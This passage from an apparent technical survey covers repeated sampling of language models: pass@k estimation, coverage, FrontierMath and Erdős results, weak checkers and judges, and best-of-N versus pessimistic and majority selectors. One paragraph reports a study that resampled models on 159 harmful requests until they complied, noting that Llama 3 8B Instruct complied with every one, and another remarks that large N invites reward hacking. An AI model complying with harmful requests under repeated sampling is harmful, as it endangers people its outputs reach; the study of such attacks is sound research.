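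*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov et al., 2025) measured the drop for single responses. Judges with experience of mathematical olympiads or national selection for them graded proofs that had reached correct final answers on competition problems. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%. If 30% of the correct responses to each problem failed this requirement, 1/p would rise by a factor of only 1.4.

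With repeated sampling, however, the effect of requiring sound reasoning depends heavily on which problems lose their correct responses. Suppose a model gets the right answer to one problem in 3% of samples, always through bad reasoning. The requirement lowers the chance of at least one success by 3 percentage points with one sample and by 86 points with 64. On another problem, the model gets the right answer in 60% of samples, including 50% where the reasoning is also sound. There the requirement lowers the chance by 10 points with one sample and by almost nothing with 64.

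Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, introduced CoT-Pass@k, a stricter version of pass@k, for this purpose. A sample counts only if its answer is correct and a language model judge accepts its chain of thought, the reasoning written before the answer. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, applied the metric to 64 samples per problem on four sets of competition problems in English, Portuguese and Turkish. The table shows their averages.

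| Models solving the problems | Drop from pass@1 | Drop from pass@64 | Correct answers with accepted reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 2.7 points | 19.7 points | 61.6% |
| Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 | 2.0 points | 4.1 points | 94.8% |

The older Qwen2.5 models rarely got an answer right on the first try, so the judge's rejections could barely lower their success rate at one sample. At 64 samples they reached correct answers on more problems, but often the judge accepted none of their solutions to a problem. Their success rate on the Turkish olympiad fell by 34 to 47 points. The newer models usually had dozens of correct samples for each problem they solved, so a few rejections didn't change whether it counted as solved. For one of them, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the success rate didn't fall on any of the four sets.

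Human checks support the finding for older models. Wen and colleagues read many solutions by a Qwen2.5 base model and found that it often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had annotators check solutions with correct answers for skipped steps, logical errors, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts. Such errors were more common on harder problems, and taking more samples did not remove them. Pass@N was much higher than best-of-N when only answers counted, but the gap was smaller when the reasoning also had to be sound, so many of the extra answers found by sampling came from flawed reasoning. The study did not include models trained to produce long chains of thought.

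The 4.1-point drop for newer models is less certain, because the judges are poor at finding mistakes. Taşaltı and colleagues planted errors in 720 correct solutions by newer models and gave the altered solutions to three judges.

| Version of the solution | V4-Flash accepts | Qwen3.6 accepts | R1-distill accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed mid-solution | 93% | 98% | 92% |
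| Final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer used throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

None of the judges reacted to a wrong number in the middle of a solution. The first two usually rejected a wrong final answer, but accepted it more often when the reasoning contained the same wrong number. They seem to have checked mainly whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. R1-distill, the judge Wen and colleagues used, accepted most wrong answers.

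*LogicGraph* (2026) gives an example of judges missing a gap in reasoning. A model drew a conclusion from two facts without citing the rule that connects them. A formal checker rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it, probably because they filled in the missing rule themselves.

The true drop for newer models may therefore be larger than 4.1 points. Judges can also make the drop look too large, because some run out of tokens before reaching a verdict and so fail to approve solutions they might have accepted. Proofs in a formal language such as Lean avoid both problems because a program checks every step.

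### The best response on a graded scale

When quality is a matter of degree, the hardest target to cover is the best possible response. Only one text may qualify, in which case the p in 1/p is the probability of that text.

Consider again a text made of 1,000 choices between two options, where the base policy chooses evenly. Suppose one option is always better and each better choice adds 0.001 to the reward. The base policy's expected reward is then 0.5. Several comparators improve on it, at very different costs in coverage:

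| Comparator | Expected reward | C | C∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the better choice 50.5% of the time | 0.505 | 1.1 | 21,000 |
| Base policy without its worst 18% of texts | 0.505 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Best 1% of the base policy's texts | 0.54 | 100 | 100 |
| Makes the better choice 60% of the time | 0.60 | 10^17 | 10^79 |
| Base policy's texts worth at least 0.6 | 0.60 | 7 billion | 7 billion |
| Always makes the better choice | 1 | 10^301 | 10^301 |

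The first two comparators have the same expected reward, so the 21,000 comes from how the first spreads its small improvement over the text. The second gets the same improvement by applying a pass mark to whole texts, which turns a graded task into a right-or-wrong one, where p is the share of the base policy's texts that pass.

Choosing a better comparator is not enough for larger improvements. As explained earlier, the best policy with no density ratio above M uses only the top 1/M of the base policy's texts. In this example, any comparator with an expected reward of 0.6 has a C∞ in the billions. Best-of-1,000 with a perfect reward model reaches an expected reward of only about 0.55.

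The example supports Sriraman and Block's doubt about bounded density ratios on graded tasks, at least when the text is long, its quality is the sum of many small choices, and the comparator is much better than the base policy's usual output. Their doubt is less convincing when quality depends mostly on one decision. If an essay is good whenever it uses a certain idea, and the base policy uses that idea once in 50 attempts, a comparator that always uses it can have a C∞ of 50 however long the essay is.

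It is therefore harmless to assume uniform coverage for mathematics with a known answer, code that only has to pass tests, formal proofs, and open-ended writing with a pass mark. In these cases the number of samples needed still depends on p, which can be very small. The assumption is unrealistic for a long report or story that has to be better than the base policy's usual work in hundreds of small ways at once.

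## How much coverage real models show under repeated sampling

For a right-or-wrong task, coverage of correct answers on one prompt is determined by p, the chance that a single sample is correct. Researchers estimate p by sampling many times and counting successes. Their results show that coverage varies widely across problems. A model may solve half of a benchmark's problems within a few attempts, yet fail thousands of times in a row on some of the rest.

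### Estimating pass@k from n samples

Suppose a model gets c of n samples right on one problem. If each sample has probability p of being correct, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to replace p with c/n, but this estimate is too low on average. With p = 0.2, the true pass@5 is 0.67, while estimates from ten samples average 0.59. The curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

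The standard estimate avoids this bias:

pass@k ≈ 1 − (ways to choose k of the n − c wrong responses)/(ways to choose k of all n responses).

The pass@k estimate is the share of all possible groups of k sampled responses that contain a correct one. Each group consists of k independent draws, so it contains a correct response with probability pass@k, and the average over all groups has the same expected value. With two correct responses out of ten, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five are all wrong, so the estimate is 0.78. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) applies this estimate to 256 samples per problem and recommends reporting the curve from k = 1 to 256, because training can raise one end while lowering the other.

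The formula works only for k up to n. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that estimates for larger k depend on assumptions, however many problems the benchmark has. Success counts from n samples per problem determine only the first n moments of the distribution of p (its mean, its mean square and so on), while pass@k depends on the first k. For example, suppose 90% of the problems on each of two benchmarks have p = 1, and the rest have p = 0 on the first benchmark and p = 0.00001 on the second. With 100 samples per problem, the results look almost the same. With a million, pass@k stays at 90% on the first and reaches nearly 100% on the second.

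### What zero successes prove

After n failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a run of failures would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n for large n.

If a model fails on all 1,000 samples for a problem, the chance that a single sample is correct could be anywhere from zero to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If it is 0.3%, another 10,000 samples would almost certainly include a correct answer. After only 32 failures, the chance could be as high as 9%, and after three failures, 63%.

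Finite sampling cannot distinguish a zero probability from a very small one, so *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) asks whether successes are common enough to find within a feasible budget. Brown and colleagues likewise point out that a model that gives every text a nonzero probability will solve every problem with unlimited samples.

### From 2024 to 2026: large gains, but uneven ones

Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per problem on two sets of math word problems, one of formal proofs and one of programming contest problems. They made 250 attempts per problem on SWE-bench Lite, where models must fix real software bugs. On 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000, leaving two problems unsolved. The models they tested are now several generations old.

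*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent measurements of OLMo-3 7B, an open model, after ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics or code. The table combines some of these results with those of Brown and colleagues. Its last column shows what the pass rate would be at the same single-sample accuracy if every problem had the same p.

| Model and task | pass@1 | pass@k | With equal p |
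|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, MATH (2024) | 0.27% | 57% (k = 10,000) | 100% |
| Gemma-2B, programming contests (2024) | 0.02% | 7.1% (k = 10,000) | 86% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite (2024) | 15.9% | 56% (k = 250) | 100% |
| OLMo-3 7B, AIME competition problems (2026) | 3.7% | 15% (k = 16) | 45% |
| OLMo-3 7B, hardest MATH problems (2026) | 24.8% | 66% (k = 16) | 99% |
| OLMo-3 7B, short programs in HumanEval+ (2026) | 45.1% | 77% (k = 16) | 100% |

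In every row, repeated sampling helps a lot, but much less than one would expect from the average accuracy. Most of the successes come from a minority of problems, so extra samples often go to problems that the model already solves or almost never solves. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls the resulting loss a correlation tax, because two samples on the same problem tend to succeed or fail together.

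Eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, solved none of the programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts each. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too little code.

### Why the average follows a power law

Brown and colleagues found that the logarithm of average pass@k often followed a power law in k, although the fit was poor for the formal proofs. When pass@k is close to 1, the share of unsolved problems therefore falls roughly in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant b. This is much slower than the exponential fall of (1 − p)^k for a single problem.

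*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* attributes the difference to how p varies across problems. After k samples, the problems still unsolved are mostly those with p below about 1/k. If the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the share of problems with p below 1/k is proportional to k^(−b), which is the observed power law. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b requires a density of this form near zero.

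The explanation is supported by data from Pythia models on 128 MATH problems and from attempts to make well-known models comply with 159 harmful requests. In the second dataset, a harmful reply counts as a success, so a high pass@k is undesirable. In both datasets, the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially as samples increased, while the average failure rate usually followed a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B Instruct, which complied with every harmful request within the sampling budget. Because no group of requests was very resistant, its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

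The paper also uses the explanation to forecast pass@k. It fits a distribution to the estimated values of p, choosing its shape so that the right share of problems falls below the smallest measurable value, and then predicts pass@k from that distribution. On synthetic data that followed a power law, this recovered the exponent b with about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to the pass@k curve. But on a real benchmark, the fitted shape may not continue below the measurable range, and if some problems have p = 0, pass@k has a ceiling that the forecast does not account for.

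### The FrontierMath ceiling

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Most answers are large integers or complicated expressions, so guessing almost never works. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in the three lower tiers.

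| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Fall in unsolved problems from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 (29%) | |
| 2 | 101 (35%) | 8% |
| 4 | 114 (39%) | 7% |
| 8 | 123 (42%) | 5% |
| 16 | 130 (45%) | 4% |
| 32 | 134 (46%) | 2.5% |

The fraction of unsolved problems that each doubling removes (last column) shrinks, whereas under a power law it would eventually stay constant. This suggests that a large group of problems have p at or near zero. Epoch AI extrapolated the trend and estimated that GPT-5's coverage would level off below 50%.

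As a check, the researcher picked ten of the 125 problems that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each. All of these runs failed. This rules out the possibility that more runs would solve a very large number of the 125 problems, but not that they would solve a moderate number. Even if 100 more runs were certain to solve 30 of them, ten random picks would miss all 30 about 6% of the time. Solving those 30 would raise pass@k by 10 points.

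Adding other models raised coverage less than one might expect. Together, all the runs Epoch AI had collected solved 57% of the problems, and GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other run had. ChatGPT Agent, the only system with web search, solved 14 that no other system had. Epoch AI guessed that coverage would level off below 70% even with repeated runs of all these models.

Eight months later, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 87% on the same three tiers and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest set. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 98% on Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The 70% ceiling was a limit for the models of October 2025, and newer models with better single-sample accuracy exceeded it.

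Errors in the benchmark also account for part of the ceiling. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June 2026 update corrected 123 problems in the three lower tiers and removed five, so about 43% of the original set had errors. Epoch AI had allowed for 10% when it estimated the ceiling. If a problem's answer key is wrong, every correct response is marked wrong and the measured p is zero. The newer scores are therefore not directly comparable with the old ceiling, and the scores alone don't show how much of the rise came from better models.

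Brown and colleagues found the same issue on a smaller scale. Given 10,000 attempts at each of 128 school-level word problems, Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved all but one at least once, and the official answer to that one was wrong. The weaker 8B model was marked correct on it because it sometimes gave the same wrong answer.

### Agents and open problems

For agents, which act over many steps, one sample is a whole attempt, and its probability of success, p, depends on how long the attempt may last. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) varies both the number of attempts and the number of rounds of interaction with the environment. On questions that require comparing facts, going from one attempt to 64 without interaction raised an untrained base model's success rate by only about 5 points. Allowing one round of interaction raised it by 26 points with a single attempt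 and by 75 points with 32 attempts. An agent's low pass@k may therefore reflect a tight limit on its actions more than poor coverage.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, is a harder test. It uses 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. An agent succeeded if it produced a proof or disproof that a formal checker accepted. With one attempt and a $300 budget per conjecture, GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and four other models resolved none.

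They also made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using various budgets and settings. Across all attempts, it resolved five conjectures:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| #74 | 6 of 6 |
| #126 | 4 of 4 |
| #1 | 2 of 4 |
| #548 | 1 of 3 |
| #571 | 1 of 3 |

All 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures failed. Each conjecture had only two to five attempts, so any one of them could still have a fairly high p. But taken together, the failures imply that the average success rate per attempt was at most about 1.7%, with 95% confidence, if attempts on the same conjecture are treated as equivalent. If even two of the conjectures had p = 0.5 and three attempts each, the chance of all six attempts failing would be under 2%.

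Success rates were very uneven across conjectures. The model solved two of them on every attempt and dozens of them on none. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

As with FrontierMath, some of the problems left unsolved in these attempts were solved later. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by October 29, 2026, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. The 17 include the five that GPT-6 Astra resolved in the attempts above. A solution from another system or a person shows that a conjecture can be settled, but not how likely GPT-6 Astra was to settle it in a $300 attempt.

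The per-attempt success rate p is also very uncertain when only one of a few attempts succeeds. Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* describes a problem with seven conceptual steps that one of eleven attempts solved. The 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 0.2% to 41%, so a correct answer could take anywhere from about two attempts to more than 400 on average.

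All these tasks have clear pass/fail criteria. To measure pass@k on open-ended writing, researchers would first have to agree on a pass mark, and the result would depend on how high they set it.

### High pass@k with infinite average 1/p

A benchmark can have excellent pass@k while its average coverage coefficient is infinite. Suppose p follows a Beta(0.5, 1.5) distribution across problems, a standard curve on the interval from 0 to 1 with density

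(2/π) · p^(−1/2) · (1 − p)^(1/2).

The density of p, the chance that a single sample solves a given problem, has a mean of 0.25 and a median of about 0.16, so half the problems take an average of about six samples or fewer to get a correct answer. Averaging (1 − p)^k, the chance that all k samples are wrong, over this density gives a failure rate of about 1.13/√k for large k.

| k | Average pass@k |
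|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 66% |
| 100 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 96.4% |
| 10,000 | 98.9% |

Now take the comparator that keeps only the base policy's correct responses. As the previous section showed, its C and C∞ on each prompt are both 1/p. The average of 1/p is

(2/π) · ∫ p^(−3/2) · (1 − p)^(1/2) dp, from 0 to 1,

which is infinite. Near zero, each hundredfold drop in p makes problems ten times rarer but a hundred times more expensive, so the contribution to the average grows tenfold. The same happens for any power law with an exponent b of 1 or less that continues all the way to zero.

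A real benchmark has finitely many problems, so the average 1/p is finite if the model can solve them all. But among 128 problems drawn from this distribution, the hardest would typically have a p of about 1 in 27,000 and would alone add about 200 to the average.

In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N's failure rate is at most the average of 1/p, divided by N. For the Beta example, that bound is infinite at every N, but the actual failure rate at N = 10,000 is 1.1%.

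The coverage profile is far more informative here. Cov_N is the share of prompts with p at or below 1/N. At N = 10,000, Cov_N is about 1.3%, close to the actual failure rate, and E_N is 0.8%.

### Choosing N for one prompt or for the average

For a single prompt with known p, about log(1/δ)/p samples keep the chance of failure below δ. Across many prompts, the number depends on whether the target is a low average failure rate or reliable success on each prompt. In the Beta example:

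| Target | Samples per prompt |
|---|---|
| Average failure rate of 5% | about 510 |
| Average failure rate of 1% | about 12,700 |
| At least 95% success on each of the easiest 95% of prompts | about 1,900 |
| At least 95% success on every prompt | no finite number |

Cutting the average failure rate to a fifth takes 25 times as many samples. An average failure rate of 5% can also be spread unevenly across prompts. With 510 samples, the model almost always solves most prompts, but it fails more often than it succeeds on nearly 5% of them. The average guarantee would be of little use to someone whose work consists of the prompts it usually fails.

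An average target seems reasonable for a company answering many unrelated questions, provided the test prompts resemble its users' prompts. For one important problem, the average over other problems is a poor guide, and a few pilot samples on that problem may be more useful.

A perfect checker greatly reduces the number of samples used under a large limit, because sampling can stop at the first success. With a limit of 10,000 in the Beta example, the average is only about 224 samples per prompt, and half of all samples go to the 1.1% of prompts that end in failure. Without a checker, the selector has to draw all N samples even on easy prompts, which also exposes those prompts to the extra reward hacking that a large N can bring.

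### What distorts the measurements

Lucky guesses and faulty reasoning can inflate pass@k, especially when k is large. Qu recommends checking a random sample of successful responses and reporting how many lack valid reasoning.

Weak tests similarly inflate measured coverage on code. If the tests accept 1% of wrong programs, a model that cannot solve a problem will still appear to solve it within 250 attempts 92% of the time. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent verdicts on the same program, although removing those problems hardly changed the overall results. Tests can also lower measured coverage by rejecting correct programs. For 35 of 122 programming-contest problems, the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct.

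Contamination means that the training data contains answers to test problems, or something close to those answers. It can give a model a high p on those problems without similar coverage of new ones, and it is often hard to detect. OpenAI has access to many FrontierMath solutions, so Epoch AI compares scores on those problems with scores on the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on the lower tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the problems whose solutions OpenAI can access and 42% on the others. On Tier 4, the scores were 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. On one Tier 4 problem, the model seems to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Models can't have copied solutions to the Erdős conjectures from before the benchmark began, because none existed,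 but published solutions may enter the training data of later models.

Temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, changes p. Suppose a solution needs one insight that the model gives a probability of 1%, followed by 100 routine steps that it gets right 99% of the time each. At every point, there is one alternative.

| Temperature | Chance of the insight | Chance of all routine steps | p |
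|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 99% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1% | 37% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 9% | 0.007% | 0.0006% |

The middle setting is best here because the model rarely produces the insight with too little randomness and makes mistakes in the rest of the solution with too much. A pass@k figure therefore describes a model at a particular temperature. If researchers try several temperatures on the test problems and report only the best result, the figure will tend to be too high. Some programs also remove the least likely tokens before sampling, which can reduce a small p to exactly zero.

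### What has been measured and what has only a proxy

Repeated sampling measures some of the theory's quantities directly, but only for tasks with reliable right-or-wrong grading.

| Quantity | Evidence from real language models |
|---|---|
| pass@k, for k up to the number of samples | Direct, unbiased estimates |
| 1/p on one prompt, which equals C and C∞ for the comparator that keeps only correct responses | Estimates where the model succeeds several times; only a lower limit where it never does |
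| Average of 1/p over prompts | No reliable estimate if some prompts remain unsolved |
| Cov_N and E_N for the same comparator | Approximate estimates from success counts, if N is well below the number of samples |
| Cov_N against the training data's distribution | pass@k as a proxy |
| C, C∞ and E_M for graded quality | No direct measurement in these studies |

Malladi and colleagues use pass@16 as a proxy for the coverage profile. This is sensible when the data often contain correct responses, but pass@k can be high even when the profile is poor, because it counts correct answers reached by methods absent from the data.

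## Whether the selector finds the good outputs that are present

A high pass@k means that the samples usually include a correct answer, but the user gets only one sample. Good coverage is of little use if the selector can't tell which samples are correct. An early paper on this problem, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), points out that most checkers sometimes accept a wrong answer. Drawing more samples doesn't make the checker more reliable, so its errors limit accuracy however large the sampling budget is.

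Brown and colleagues found that increasing the number of samples per MATH problem from 100 to 10,000 brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct's pass@k close to 100%. When voting or a reward model chose the answer, the same increase raised accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.4% at best.

### The false-acceptance ceiling

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p, and a checker accepts a fraction T of correct answers and a fraction F of wrong ones. The selector draws answers until the checker accepts one, and returns it. A draw is both correct and accepted with probability pT, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)F. Earlier rejections don't change these odds, because the draws are independent. The returned answer is therefore correct with probability

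ceiling = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

If the selector must stop after N draws, its accuracy is this ceiling times the probability that the checker accepts anything at all.

Take p = 0.01 and a checker that accepts 90% of correct answers. The table compares two false-acceptance rates.

| N | pass@N | Accuracy, F = 5% | Accuracy, F = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 8.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 14.6% | 36.3% |
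| 500 | 99.3% | 15.4% | 97.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 15.4% | 98.9% |

A checker that is wrong about 5% of wrong answers sounds fairly good, but wrong answers are 99 times as common as correct ones here, so most of what it accepts is wrong. In terms of odds,

odds that an accepted answer is correct = p/(1 − p) · T/F.

For 90% of accepted answers to be correct at p = 0.01, the checker has to be about 900 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one. At p = 0.000001, it has to be about nine million times as likely. Large sampling budgets are mostly useful for problems with a small p, which also need the most reliable checkers.

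The earlier regret guarantees are too loose to be informative in this example. The coverage coefficient C is 100, and the first checker's mean squared error ε² is about 0.05, so √(C·ε²) is 2.2, which exceeds the full reward range. The second checker's mean squared error is about 0.0011, which gives 0.33, but the actual shortfall with unlimited samples is only 0.011. Most of the second checker's squared error comes from rejecting correct answers, and because it accepts so few wrong ones, these rejections mainly increase the number of draws needed.

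The ceiling applies to a selector that uses only the checker's verdicts. In 500 samples, the first checker accepts an average of about 4.5 correct answers and 25 wrong ones. If the correct answers are all the same and the wrong ones are all different, returning the most common accepted answer succeeds about 94% of the time. Several of the selectors below use how often an answer recurs, which the verdicts alone don't provide.

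### Programs that pass weak tests

Stroebl and colleagues studied the ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used the tests that come with each task as the checker. They then used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests, to find out which accepted programs were correct. For each model, they used at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

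One task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also rounds each number down to an integer, and it passed because the original tests contain only integers.

Programs that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For many of these models, a passing program was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study. Resampling against the same tests could not make them as accurate as that single GPT-4o attempt, however many samples were drawn.

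Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs. At least part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. A weaker model writes fewer correct programs, so more of the programs that pass the tests would be wrong even if its wrong programs were no harder to catch. By the formula, if the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones, accepted programs are correct 96% of the time at p = 0.87 but only 37% of the time at p = 0.13.

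By the same arithmetic, an accepted program becomes less trustworthy after several rejections. Stroebl and colleagues fit a simple model to Llama 3.1 8B in which 58% of tasks are easy (p = 0.87), 42% are hard (p = 0.13), and the tests are those just described. Each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard, and an accepted program is less likely to be correct on a hard task.

| Attempt | Probability that the task is hard | Probability that an accepted program is correct |
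|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best policy here is to give up after two attempts. If wrong programs do no harm, resampling is still worthwhile, since unlimited attempts raise accuracy from 56% to 72%. In the real data, when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models shown. When wrong programs did enough harm, the best policy was to make no attempts.

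These models are several generations old, and the tests were unusually weak. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct, and tasks like these account for most of the effect. An engineer could raise the ceiling by writing better tests, but programmers often have no human-written tests. Stroebl and colleagues warn that model-written tests may also reject correct programs.

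### Making the checker stricter

Many checkers give a score, and the engineer chooses the score above which an answer passes. A higher threshold reduces both T and F, and the ceiling rises only if F falls proportionally more. Here is an example at p = 0.01:

| Threshold | T | F | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| Medium | 50% | 0.5% | 50% |
| High | 5% | 0.1% | 34% |

The high threshold does worse than the medium one because a few wrong answers get extremely high scores. Best-of-N has the same problem at large N, when it returns answers from the very top of the score range.

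The curve of T against F over all thresholds is the checker's ROC curve. *ROC-n-reroll* proves that accuracy on a given problem depends on the shape of this curve. When the curve is concave, meaning that stricter thresholds never lower the ceiling, returning the first answer above a threshold beats best-of-N with the same amount of computation. With unlimited computation the two methods reach the same accuracy, and experiments on GSM8K and MATH problems with Qwen and Llama models as checkers support this. A reward model's value at large N therefore depends on its very highest scores, and its average accuracy predicts that value poorly.

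In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) found that a model's performance kept improving as it drew more random samples and did more checking of its own responses. This method raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's results on popular benchmarks above those of o1-Preview, a model trained for reasoning. The finding is compatible with the ceiling, because Stroebl and colleagues kept the checker fixed while Zhao and colleagues also increased the amount of checking.

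Repeated checks can help a great deal if their mistakes are independent. Suppose an answer must pass the 90%/5% checker three times. A correct answer does so 73% of the time and a wrong one about once in 8,000, so the ceiling at p = 0.01 rises from 15% to 98%. But some wrong answers may contain an error that the model misses on every check. If 1% of wrong answers do, the ceiling after three checks is about 42%, and further checks only lower it by rejecting more correct answers.

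Wrongly rejecting correct answers does more harm when the checker guides generation. In verifier-guided search, the checker scores partial solutions, and the model continues only the promising ones. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this method with two 7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K and MATH. The search beat repeated sampling when there were few samples, but its advantage shrank as the number of samples grew, and it eventually did worse. The checker sometimes discarded every path that led to a correct answer, particularly on hard or unfamiliar problems. Repeated sampling can recover from a wrong rejection by drawing another sample, but the search can't recover if it has discarded all the partial solutions that could lead to a correct answer.

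### Best-of-N and pessimism with learned reward models

Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N with InferenceTimePessimism, their cautious selector, on GSM8K, MATH, and the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They drew 20,000 responses per prompt from each of several small open models and simulated the selectors on random subsets of these responses. Four reward models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters scored the responses. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over the base policy, Phi-3-Mini, when each selector could use up to 8,192 responses.

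| Task and selector | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | Armo-RM (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best-of-N | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| GSM8K, pessimism | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| MMLU, best-of-N | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MMLU, pessimism | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MATH, best-of-N | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |
| MATH, pessimism | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |

Pessimism has the higher average in eight of the twelve comparisons, but the margins of error are about ±1 on GSM8K and ±4 to ±6 on the other two tasks, so only the GSM8K result with OASST is a clear difference. The reward model was little help in that comparison. Best-of-N did worse than a single sample, and pessimism did about as well as one.

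Even that comparison favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues report its best β but keep N fixed at 8,192 for best-of-N. Tuning N would have removed the loss, since best-of-N with N = 1 is the base policy and has zero lift. In their plots for this task and reward model, best-of-N's accuracy rises at first and falls only at larger N, while pessimism's accuracy with a tuned β does not fall. The experiment is good evidence that pessimism is safer when N is too large, but weaker evidence that it beats a well-tuned best-of-N.

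Huang and colleagues suspect the two are close because every task has right-or-wrong answers, which makes C and C∞ equal and best-of-N near-optimal at a suitable N. They expect a larger difference if graders also judge the proofs. That seems doubtful if each proof either passes or fails, since C and C∞ are equal then too. Giving partial credit for incomplete proofs would be a better test.

The choice of reward model made more difference than the choice of selector. On MATH, best-of-N gained 3% with OASST and 42% with Llama-RM. It gained only about half as much with the 7-billion-parameter Armo-RM as with the 3-billion-parameter Llama-RM, so a reward model's size did not reliably predict the gain.

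### Selectors that use frequency

Majority voting needs no reward model. It draws N responses, groups them by final answer and returns the most common answer. With enough samples it succeeds whenever the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one, even if most answers are wrong.

Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.30 and its closest rival 0.25. The rival gets at least as many votes as the correct answer about a quarter of the time with 100 samples and about 2% of the time with 1,000. If the rival has probability 0.40 instead, the accuracy of voting falls from 30% with one sample to about 10% with 100, and approaches zero as more are drawn. Good coverage doesn't help in this case, because voting selects the most common answer, even if many samples contain the correct one.

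Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove in *Best-of-Majority* that weighting each vote by the reward model's score can still fail, even with perfect scores and unlimited samples. For example, the best answer might have reward 1 and probability 0.2, while a mediocre one has reward 0.5 and probability 0.5. Weighted by reward, the mediocre answer wins by 0.25 to 0.20, whereas best-of-N would easily find the best answer. The failure depends on partial credit, because on a right-or-wrong task a perfect reward model could give wrong answers zero weight.

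Their own selector, Best-of-Majority, uses frequency only as a filter. It discards every answer that makes up less than a fraction α of the samples, then returns the remaining answer that the reward model scores highest. The idea is that a reward model is least reliable on answers the base policy rarely gives.

The theory assumes one best answer, so C = C∞ = 1/p, and sets α = 3/(4C). With about 16·C·log(C/ε²) samples or more, the filter almost always keeps the best answer and removes any answer with a probability below 1/(4C). If the reward model is off by Δ on an answer that survives, that answer alone adds at least Δ²/(4C) to the mean squared error, so Δ is at most 2√(C·ε²). The resulting guarantee is

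regret ≲ ε_opt + √(C·ε²),

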